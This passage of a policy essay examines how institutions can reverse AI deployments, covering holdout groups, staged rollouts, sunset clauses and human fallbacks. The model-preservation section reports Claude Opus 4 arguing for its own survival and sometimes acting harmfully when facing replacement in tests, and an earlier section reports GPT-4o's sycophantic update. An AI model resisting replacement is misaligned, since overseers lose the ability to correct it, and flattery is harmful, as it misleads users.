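where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference. The 16 comes from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent significance threshold. Here the difference is 0.01 standard deviations, so the agency needs about 160,000 people in each group, or 320,000 claims in all. That is more than a year and a half of its whole caseload. Halving the effect would quadruple the number.

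Once the AI handles every claim, the agency has no second group to compare against, however many claims there are. It can still compare claimants' debts this year with those from before the launch, but rents, wages, jobs and benefit rules will have changed too, and any of them can move average debt by £20. To create a new comparison group, the agency would have to stop using the AI for some claimants, and from year 2 it has nobody to decide their claims.

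A holdout avoids this with few staff. If officers keep 5 per cent of claims, they decide 10,000 a year, which takes 20 officers at 500 claims each. The AI's group is so large that it adds almost no noise to the comparison, so the holdout needs only about 5,000 claims to detect the one-point gap in premature closures, and it reaches that number in six months. If the consequences take another two years to appear in debt and eviction records, an agency that kept checking those records could learn of the problem in about year 3 instead of year 6, and spare roughly 6,000 people.

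Even six years of the same holdout would not be enough to detect the £20 loss, since it would provide 60,000 claims and an effect that small needs about 80,000. The agency would need to hold back a larger share or accept that it can't detect harms below a certain size.

Holdouts can also fail to reveal harm. Officers in the held-back group may share an office and a target with colleagues who use the AI, and start closing cases as quickly as they do. The gap between the groups then shrinks, although the harm has spread to both. Holdouts also raise a fairness objection, since two people with the same entitlement get different treatment by lottery. That seems defensible while nobody knows which group is better off, as in a drug trial. It gets harder to defend politically each year, because everyone can see that the held-back claimants wait longer, but not yet what they gain. *SQR* mentions that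 Google has used long-running experiments to study how users' responses to advertisements change over time, but it offers no general rule for when a long-term holdout is worth keeping.

### OpenAI's update: a fast fault and the wrong gate

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through most of these steps and still reached all users. OpenAI tested it on a small share of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

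The trial was probably large enough. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. One per cent of them would have made a group of five million, enough to detect a difference of about 0.002 standard deviations. But the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery, so a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

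Anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation, and the company rolled back the update within days. Before the rollback began, it reduced the effect by changing the model's standing instructions. Harm to people who acted on the model's encouragement, for instance by making an impulsive decision, would take much longer to appear, and the trial did not measure it.

OpenAI also found that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. A gate therefore has to test the finished system, even when every component has passed. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give feedback. The new launch policy addresses the failure directly, but the early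 phase may help less because people who volunteer to try new models are unlikely to be the ones most at risk from a flattering one.

### Utah's prescribing pilots: gates with numbers

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

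The design also limits the damage by letting the system choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and by excluding severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, so the company has a reason to care about faults that appear after a stage has ended.

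By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious reaction would rule out only rates above 3 per cent, and 500 would rule out rates above 0.6 per cent. Those limits are reasonable for skin creams. Most of the likely faults would also show up quickly. A physician can spot an unsuitable prescription the same day, and a patient whose skin burns will notice within days or weeks.

Other faults could cause harm more slowly. If the approved list includes antibiotic creams, which doctors often prescribe for acne, a system that chose them slightly too often would add to bacterial resistance. That harm would build up over years and fall partly on people who never used the app. Ending a stage after a set number of patients would not protect against it, because a popular app might sign up 600 patients in a few weeks.

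A gate also needs a required result. Utah has published such requirements for another pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree on more than 98 per cent of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rises to 99 per cent. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly. The system must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, or if the patient asks.

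These gates are decent at catching errors that show up quickly. To pass the first, the AI can have at most four disagreements in 250. An AI that physicians would disagree with 3 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 13 per cent chance of passing, and at 5 per cent the chance is less than 1 per cent. Tightening the standard at the point where human approval stops also makes sense.

Agreement rates are much worse at detecting a value error, because they ignore which way the disagreements go. In the agency's silent running, the AI and the officers agreed on 96 per cent of claims, disagreeing on 40 in 1,000. An unbiased system that disagreed 20 times in each direction would have the same agreement rate. The agency could count the two kinds of disagreement separately with almost no extra work. It would still have to decide whether the officers were right, because physicians and officers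 have their own biases, which an AI can reproduce while agreeing with them perfectly.

Outsiders may also disagree with those running the rollout about when to stop. Earlier in 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to shut down Doctronic's staged pilot, as Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports. The company pointed out that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase, and state officials replied that they vet each safety plan thoroughly and consult specialists. A trigger for stopping, agreed in advance, could have narrowed the dispute to whether the system had met it.

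### Waymo's freeways: a rare fault that came back

Waymo stages the rollout of its driverless taxis by place and type of road. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* dates the first public freeway rides to November 2025. A year later, the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

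*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a fault that sometimes led its cars to drive at speed into freeway construction zones. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and there were five more such events on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July.

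On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions in the construction zone (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

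A car in a closed lane is obvious at once, but the fault was rare. Five months of public freeway rides passed before the first event in the filing, and more than four months passed after the software update before it happened again. Several weeks without an event therefore gave little assurance that the repair had worked.

The clusters also suggest why a large number of cases without failures can mislead. In May, Waymo said that its cars went through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Under the rule of three, a single day without failures would give an upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. But the rule assumes independent cases, and Waymo's cars run the same software. When one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too, which is how seven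 went wrong in a day. The useful count is the number of different closures the cars have met, which is far smaller. The benefits agency has the same problem, because a single model reads all its claims and will make the same mistake on every file of a certain kind.

The withdrawal was quick and caused fairly little disruption because Waymo owns all the affected cars and could return them to ordinary streets, where it had kept its earlier service running. Passengers had slower journeys. An institution that shuts down each stage when it starts the next cannot fall back in this way.

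### How long medicines take to show their faults

New medicines go through the most thorough staged rollout in common use, with successively larger trials followed by a regulator's approval, but some still reach the market with faults. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and official safety communications for all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010.

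Of the 222 drugs, 71, or 32 per cent, had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of these drugs took between 2.5 and 6 years. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers' explanation is that most of the decisive trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients can miss a reaction that affects one person in 400. The detection lag adds to the problem, because some reactions take years to appear and a six-month trial can end before they do.

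The spread of these times also tests the exponential assumption. If the times followed an exponential distribution with a median of 4.2 years, a quarter of first events would have occurred within about 1.7 years, but it actually took 2.5 years. The drugs' problems came to light later than the formula predicts, so the formula may overstate how many problems short stages catch. The comparison is rough because the times include the time the regulator took to gather evidence and act. Including it is useful for studying reversibility, since much of it is also part of the detection lag.

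Haste also seems to matter. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, and drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate. Downing and colleagues could not show that haste caused the difference, since drugs for serious illnesses may be both more dangerous and more urgently wanted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 69 per cent of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, after a median of 2.2 years. It also counted lesser warnings, which partly explains the higher figure.

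Only three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals. In most cases, doctors kept using the drug but learned which patients should not get it. If the benefits agency found the harm early, it might similarly keep using the AI but send files with missing evidence to officers.

Delayed harms are harder to track in AI than in medicine because an AI supplier may replace its model within months, while a drug in its fourth year on sale is the same molecule that patients took in the trial. If a harm takes four years to surface, the system that caused it may be a dozen versions old, and nobody will know whether the current one shares the fault. Comparing a group that has the AI, whatever the version, with a holdout group that doesn't can at least show whether the harm continues.

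### Keeping the earlier version

A developer can roll back to an earlier model only if someone has kept it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every later model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic says it is keeping them partly so that it can make past models available again.

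Anthropic does not promise to keep old models in service. It says it has to retire some to offer new ones, because the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* records that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the company's promise to preserve model weights, which he says goes beyond anything at other AI companies, but he thinks much remains to be done to give people practical access to old models.

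Anthropic also hopes that preserving models' weights will make retirement less alarming to them, and so reduce their resistance to being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and sometimes turned to harmful behaviour when it had no acceptable way to do so. The benefit of preserving weights for model behaviour is speculative, but the measure is cheap and would be useful even without it.

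A customer needs more than preserved weights to roll back to an earlier model. The supplier holds the weights and decides whether to run them, and its promise to preserve them would lapse if the company closed. The customer would also need its old instructions, settings and connections to other software, and an old model may have security weaknesses that attackers have since learned to exploit. An institution that wants the option to roll back should negotiate a period in which the supplier keeps the previous version running, and use some of that time to practise switching back.

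After six years, the benefits agency could still use its original model to find the people it had harmed, even though it would probably not want to put the model back in service. The supplier could run the old claims through both the original model and a corrected one, and the agency could start by reopening the claims on which the two disagreed. This would work only if somebody had kept the claimants' original documents.

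## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date by which an institution must decide again whether to keep an AI system. A staged rollout requires a decision each time the institution wants to give the system more work. Once the system handles nearly every claim, no further decision is required, and it stays until someone gathers enough support to remove it.

### How an expiry date changes the default

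If nobody acts, a permanent law continues and a temporary one ends. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that this default is the only formal difference between them, and that it matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much work.

A rough calculation shows how much a sunset clause can matter. A US federal law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each is as likely to support a surveillance power as to oppose it, and each decides independently. Opponents of a permanent power need all three to repeal it, which happens one time in eight, so the power survives seven times in eight. If the power is due to expire, its supporters need all three to renew it, so it survives one time in eight, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The real effect is smaller because parties vote together. If the three always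 agreed, the power would survive half the time with or without the clause.

The argument dates back to the first Congress. In a debate over whether a law on import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date the president or a single house could block its repeal. At the benefits agency, an official who wants to remove the AI in year 6 has to win over the minister, the finance department and the managers who run it. An expiry date would instead require the AI's supporters to persuade those people to keep it.

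A deadline might also leave decision-makers better informed. Gersen traces the idea to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Hamilton expected the repeated vote to make members look at the facts again and to give the opposition a chance to alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, because legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then renew it with less scrutiny than it would have had at the start. He still favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where legislators have the most to learn. Rebecca Kysar disagrees, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

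How well a sunset clause works depends largely on whether anyone gathers evidence between the votes. Sofia Ranchordás's *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends sunset clauses for fast-changing technology, along with sunrise clauses, which delay a rule's start, and experimental regulations, which apply a rule to a small group for a set period to see how it works. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), also by Ranchordás, draws on the methods of field experiments to make such trials more transparent and objective. A legislature that followed this advice would choose its comparison group and measures before the trial began, much as the benefits agency would with a holdout, and would face the same complaint about treating similar people differently.

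Ranchordás wants regulators to favour innovation when they are unsure which rules are best, except when the doubts concern public health or safety. The agency's premature closures arguably fall under that exception, since people who wrongly lose support may lose their homes.

### What expires

An expiry date can apply to a law, a permission, a contract or a version of a model, and the consequences of doing nothing differ:

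| What expires | If nobody acts | Common way to avoid a real decision |
|---|---|---|
| A law that authorises the AI | The agency loses its authority to use it | Attach the renewal to a bill that must pass |
| A permission, such as a pilot's waiver | The ordinary rules apply again | Extend the pilot without new evidence |
| A contract | The supplier can stop providing the service | Extend it because no replacement is ready |
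| A model version | The supplier moves customers to a newer one | None needed, because the AI stays in use |

Sunset clauses for AI probably work best when attached to permissions. Many regulators already grant permissions through sandboxes, which *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes as temporary regimes that waive or modify requirements for a limited number of businesses. A permission can expire for one use of AI while the law and the rest of the contract remain in force. Retiring a model version does little for reversibility and may harm it. The supplier's customers switch to a different model without having to decide whether to keep using AI, and they may lose the version they would have rolled back to.

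An expiry date also works against those who want a law to continue. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. A sunset clause on a permission to use AI puts the burden of renewal on those who want to keep using it, but the burden falls on supporters of restraint if the clause is in a law that restrains AI.

A duty to review is much weaker than either. Article 112 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the Act periodically and report its findings. The Act stays in force whatever the Commission concludes, so changing it still requires an amendment. This is arguably right for a law that mainly restrains AI.

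Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which created the office that oversees the state's AI prescribing pilots, expires on 1 July 2027 under Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025). The original date was in May 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) postponed it and made no other substantive change, although legislators passed other AI laws in the same session, including one on mental health chatbots.

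Utah requires a committee to review some laws before they expire, and Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2026) lists them. The AI Act's repeal date is in a different chapter from that list, so legislators can apparently extend the act again without a formal review. Letting it lapse would end both the office's power to relax rules for AI companies and its supervision of the companies that benefit.

### Texas: few abolitions, many changes

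There is little research on whether expiry dates work. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) wrote that empirical studies were scarce despite a growing body of theory. Texas has one of the longest records of using them. State law abolishes an agency on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years (*Report to the 89th Legislature*, 2025). The Sunset Advisory Commission examines the agency beforehand and recommends changes.

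The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews in Texas since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews) and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work. About 84 per cent of reviews therefore left the agency in place. The reviews had more effect on how the surviving agencies work, since 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations have become law since 2001. The commission also reports a return of $17 for every dollar of its funding since 1985, but it is not a neutral judge of its own value.

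In the latest cycle, nine of the 12 bodies under review were exempt from abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). The legislature still adopted most of the recommended changes. This suggests that a permanent staff with legislators' attention can achieve a good deal without the threat of abolition, at least when legislators are willing to make the changes it recommends.

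### American surveillance powers: repeated renewal, then expiry

Surveillance powers are a harder test of sunset clauses, because the agencies that use them say lives depend on them. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, follows three disputed powers that Congress gave expiry dates. Section 215 let investigators obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to an inquiry, such as business records. Roving wiretaps let them follow a suspect from phone to phone. A "lone wolf" power, added in 2004, covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

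Congress first set the powers to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed them at least eight times. Four of the renewals lasted about three months or less, so they mostly postponed the argument. In 2009, Congress put one of these short renewals into a defence spending act, so members could not reject it without also rejecting the military's budget.

Even so, some renewals changed the rules. In 2006 Congress required investigators to give facts showing that the records they sought were relevant, and to tell the surveillance court within ten days when a roving wiretap moved to a new phone or place. A larger change came in 2015, two years after journalists revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. The powers lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits. Congress had already renewed Section 215 six times before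 the revelations, when the public could hardly object to the bulk collection because it did not know about it.

The powers expired in March 2020. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the two chambers never agreed on a text, according to the digital rights group EFF. Most of the affected law reverted to its October 2001 wording, although the government could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before they expired.

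Congress created a bigger programme, Section 702 of FISA, in 2008 to let the government collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a court order for each target. The programme also collects messages Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, according to Michigan Public (2026).

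Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 when it renewed the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). One change wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches for Americans' data into law. FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) show these searches falling 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal doesn't account for the whole drop, because the FBI already had the procedures. But an agency that needs a renewal has good reason to improve its practices before the vote, and it cannot quietly drop the rules once they are in statute.

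Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. It was the programme's first lapse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Talks had collapsed after President Trump chose a housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The deadline gave opponents leverage, but the renewal finally failed because of a dispute over an appointment rather than a review of the programme.

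Collection did not stop when the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. It had 349,823 targets in 2025, so this would mean about 1,400 applications every working day, and many targets would not meet the stricter legal test. Six days before the law expired, two Senate committee chairs were still urging the administration to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence.

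In November 2026 senior members of both parties wanted to restore the Section 702 programme before the new Congress arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, much as Congress had done with the Patriot Act powers in 2009. More than 25 civil society groups objected to skipping a separate debate. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that real reform had never felt so close. Wyden would have had much less to bargain with if Section 702 had been permanent.

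Renewal became routine for long stretches, especially when legislators could postpone the question for a few months or hide it in a larger bill. The changes of 2015 and 2024 came when critics had evidence of how the agencies were using their powers and the agencies needed votes to renew them.

### A sunset clause for the benefits agency

The benefits agency should base the length of its permission on the expected detection lag. Its 5 per cent holdout takes six months to collect enough claims, and the consequences take another two years to appear in debt and eviction records. With three months for analysis, an evaluator could report after two years and nine months. The minister could then decide at the end of year 3 whether to renew the permission, which would otherwise expire at the end of year 4.

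An annual expiry date would probably work worse than a four-year one, though it sounds stricter. The minister would make the first two decisions before the holdout had produced any evidence on debts or evictions, with only short queues and the absence of scandal to go on, and by year 3 would be renewing out of habit. A four-year term does leave claimants exposed for longer, at 2,000 extra premature closures a year, so the agency still needs its withdrawal triggers to catch faults that appear sooner. It also has to guess in advance how long harms will take to appear. A sensible guess is the time taken by the slowest serious harm anyone can name, which here is eviction.

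Permission to use the AI should lapse automatically if the evidence is missing. Otherwise, managers who expect bad results could keep the AI in use by delaying the data. The prospect of a lapse gives the AI's supporters the strongest interest in getting the records collected on time. Ministers will want an exception for honest delays. One extension of up to six months, with the reason published, would be reasonable, but a series of short extensions would repeat what happened with the Patriot Act, when Congress kept renewing powers that were due to expire.

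The evaluator should not answer to the agency or the supplier, since both may have reasons to defend the system, as the Post Office and Fujitsu did with Horizon. An audit office that reports to the legislature would be a better choice. Its fee should be fixed at the start, and it should have the right to see the claims, the holdout's results and the supplier's tests.

A sunset clause is useful only if the agency can carry on without the AI after expiry. Suppose it has kept only the 20 officers who run the holdout, and trains 80 more during the final year. Those 100 officers could decide 50,000 claims a year, a quarter of the caseload, so after a month without AI about 12,000 households would be waiting. The minister would know this before the vote and would renew regardless of what the evaluator had found. The supplier would also know, and could raise its price.

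A sunset clause can restore an old law more easily than an old institution. Congress could return to the wording of October 2001 because the text still existed, but the agency's old workforce would be gone. *After the sunset* argues more generally that a temporary law can go on affecting people's behaviour after it ends. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) suggest in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* that a temporary law could use this effect to nudge people into better habits that outlast it. A temporary permission to use AI could just as easily leave habits and staffing levels that make renewal unavoidable.

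The agency would need a fallback for its whole caseload to credibly threaten to switch the AI off. With less capacity, it could threaten a smaller restriction that it is able to carry out, such as removing only the AI's authority to recommend closing cases. If the AI recommends closing a quarter of all claims, the 100 officers could decide those claims themselves, though they would have to suspend the holdout. The AI would still draft the other decisions.

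Either kind of exit needs money reserved for it. When the agency signs the contract, it should set aside enough to train officers and run two processes during the change. The contract should also require the supplier to keep working at the agreed price until the change is complete.

### Uncertainty, lobbying and cliff edges

Companies may invest less in a system that could lose its permission in four years. Kysar counts disrupted planning among the disadvantages of temporary laws. If a supplier spends £10 million adapting its software to the agency's rules, it has to recover £2.5 million a year over four years, rather than £1 million a year over ten. The agency could pay the £10 million upfront, which would be cheaper than paying the supplier to bear the risk. It should also publish the renewal criteria, so that a supplier with a good system has less reason to fear losing permission. Some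 of the investment that a deadline discourages would make the system hard to remove, such as payments software that works with only one AI. But a deadline may also discourage useful spending, such as testing the system with unusual claims.

Each renewal vote also gives lobbyists another opportunity. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, complains that special interests have used the state's sunset process to expand government, because legislators have to pass the renewal bills. An AI supplier trying to keep its contract will have more money and better access to legislators than people whose claims the agency closed too early. Longer terms would help by reducing the number of votes, and so would a ban on adding unrelated matters to renewal bills. An independent evaluation would at least give claimants' advocates evidence to challenge the supplier's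 figures.

Kysar's objections are strongest for tax cuts, where an expiry date can make a cut look cheaper than it will be if legislators keep renewing it. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, accept the case for permanent tax laws but argue that Kysar applies it too broadly. Their reply seems right for AI permissions, where the purpose of a deadline is to reconsider the decision using evidence that was not available at the start.

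The danger to users is more serious. If the permission ended overnight, people with urgent claims could go unpaid because officials had missed a deadline. A wind-down period solves much of this, for example by letting the AI finish the claims it has started while new ones go to officers. But it also makes the decision easier to put off. Congress could delay its decision on Section 702 because existing authorisations kept the programme running for nine months after the law expired. The agency should therefore shrink the AI's share of claims each month during the wind-down, so that delay hurts the AI's supporters without leaving claimants unpaid.

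### A temporary constitution

William MacAskill applies the same idea to the whole world in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In one scenario, the country leading in AI develops an aligned system as capable as a person, then invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution. They would have to settle questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. If a month is too short, they could adopt a one-year constitution, then renegotiate it as many times as they need.

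MacAskill argues that people who would never agree to a long delay can agree to a short one, and that a little reflection may persuade them to take more time. A one-month pause in AI development could be extended in the same way. This is the hopeful counterpart to MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one.

Expiry has different effects under the two proposals. When a pause expires, AI development resumes, so people who want more time have to win every vote. Under the temporary constitution, whoever wants to keep its terms has to get them extended. The countries that did best in the first year would have a reason to seek an extension, and perhaps more power to insist on one.

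The convention would also have to agree in advance what happens if the negotiators miss their deadline. If the old constitution continues, the deadline only obliges them to review it. If it lapses with no replacement, weaker countries may accept almost any terms the strongest one offers.

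## Keeping the ability to work without AI

A sunset clause gives the benefits agency a real choice only if the agency has a fallback. Most institutions have some fallback, but usually one designed for an outage. To recover from an error in the AI's values, an institution needs people who can take over the work permanently.

### What a fallback consists of

To decide claims without the AI, the agency needs officers who can judge difficult claims, written procedures, working equipment, records a person can read, and legal authority. It must also rehearse enough to know that these work together. One missing part can make the others useless, since even 400 officers can do little with files that contain only a score.

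How much the agency needs of each part depends on whether the AI is coming back:

| Part | To get through a one-day outage | To replace the AI for good |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few officers for urgent claims | 400 officers, or time to recruit them |
| Skill | Recognising an emergency | Judging any claim, including one with an unassessed disability |
| Procedures | A short checklist | A full manual that someone updates whenever the rules change |
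| Equipment | Telephones, printed forms and a way to pay | Case software that runs with the AI disconnected |
| Records | A recent list of who is owed what | The original documents for every open claim |
| Legal authority | Power to make an emergency payment | Power to make and defend final decisions |
| Rehearsal | An afternoon with the AI switched off | Months of real claims, from application to appeal |

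Procedures and legal authority are easier to overlook than staff. Suppose the benefit rules change 30 times a year. The supplier updates the AI each time, but nobody updates the officers' manual after the old process closes in year 2, so by year 6 the manual is 120 changes out of date. Ministers may also have amended the regulations so that a decision is valid only with the system's assessment attached. Officers would then need a change in the law before they could decide claims without the system.

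When the AI has an outage, the agency needs a fallback ready the same morning. The agency has more time to respond to a value error, because it can keep running the AI while officers gradually take over.

### How much work, and for how long

In degraded operation a service continues at a lower volume or quality than normal. British financial regulators make firms decide in advance how much of this is acceptable. As Shelby explains, a firm must set an "impact tolerance", which is the longest or most extensive disruption that each important service can bear, and show that it could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario. The benefits agency could set one in terms of unpaid claims:

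backlog = (1 − s) × a × t

Here s is the share of normal volume that the fallback can handle, a is the number of new claims a day, and t is the number of working days.

About 800 claims arrive each working day. The 20 officers who run the holdout can decide 40 of them, or 5 per cent, so a one-day outage leaves 760 claims for the AI to clear once it is running again. Deciding 40 claims is probably enough for one day if the officers pick the most urgent, such as those from people with no money for food, so the agency mainly needs a quick way to sort claims.

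If the AI is not coming back, the backlog grows until the agency has enough officers. If the fallback starts x claims a year short, and each year's recruits add g claims to annual capacity, the backlog peaks at

x² / 2g

The agency can train 80 officers a year, so g is 40,000. If it starts with 100 officers, it is initially 150,000 claims a year short, and the backlog peaks at about 281,000 after nearly four years. If it starts with 300 officers, the initial shortfall is a third as large, and the backlog peaks after 15 months at about 31,000, a ninth of the earlier peak.

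No government would accept a backlog of 281,000, but an agency with 100 officers may be able to avoid one by letting the AI decide the other claims while it trains recruits. Over that period, the AI's share would fall from 75 per cent to zero, and its bias would cause about 2,800 extra premature closures. The 100 officers could prevent most of those because they have enough capacity to take over the closures first.

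A fallback that can handle a quarter of the caseload may therefore be enough to correct a value error, provided the agency knows which decisions the error affects and can safely leave the AI running. If it has to switch the AI off at once, it faces the full backlog.

### Two outages in November 2026

Two large outages showed how short-term fallbacks perform. Microsoft's office services failed worldwide for about a day on 12 November. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI, although the FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days earlier.

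Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces its outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of its email gateways. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The system could normally handle all three at once, but the defect made overloaded servers stop responding. An executive's account in Kelly (2026), *Microsoft 365 outage*, also begins with a latent defect.

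The outage affected email, Teams, stored documents and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. An office that planned to fall back on email and shared documents when Copilot was unavailable would have lost all three at once. The same could happen at the benefits agency if its AI and its officers' case software run on the same company's cloud.

The FAA had a similar weakness, as Roda points out, because its backup communications ran on the same network as its primary ones. A flood of messages destabilised that network at 17 of 22 regional control centres while a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper lines with fibre, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy,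 also blamed inadequate monitoring. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

The procedures for aircraft already in the air worked better. Duffy said these aircraft landed safely using "well-known procedures" (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*). Controllers turned away new traffic to protect the flights they already had. The benefits agency could similarly keep paying existing claimants while it delayed decisions on new claims.

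AI may have played an indirect part in other failures that week. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, cite a report that banking executives and National Security Agency officials told legislators that some rushed repairs to software flaws discovered by AI had contributed to outages. The two journalists, like the government, attribute the grounding of flights to the replacement of old wiring.

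### Hospitals on paper

Repeated ransomware attacks have given hospitals more experience than most institutions of losing a system they depend on. After an attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center worked without its electronic records for more than three weeks. It had to delay some cancer treatment, and the hospital network put its losses at over $50 million. Ireland's health service took about four months to recover from an attack in May 2021, according to PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), although the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week.

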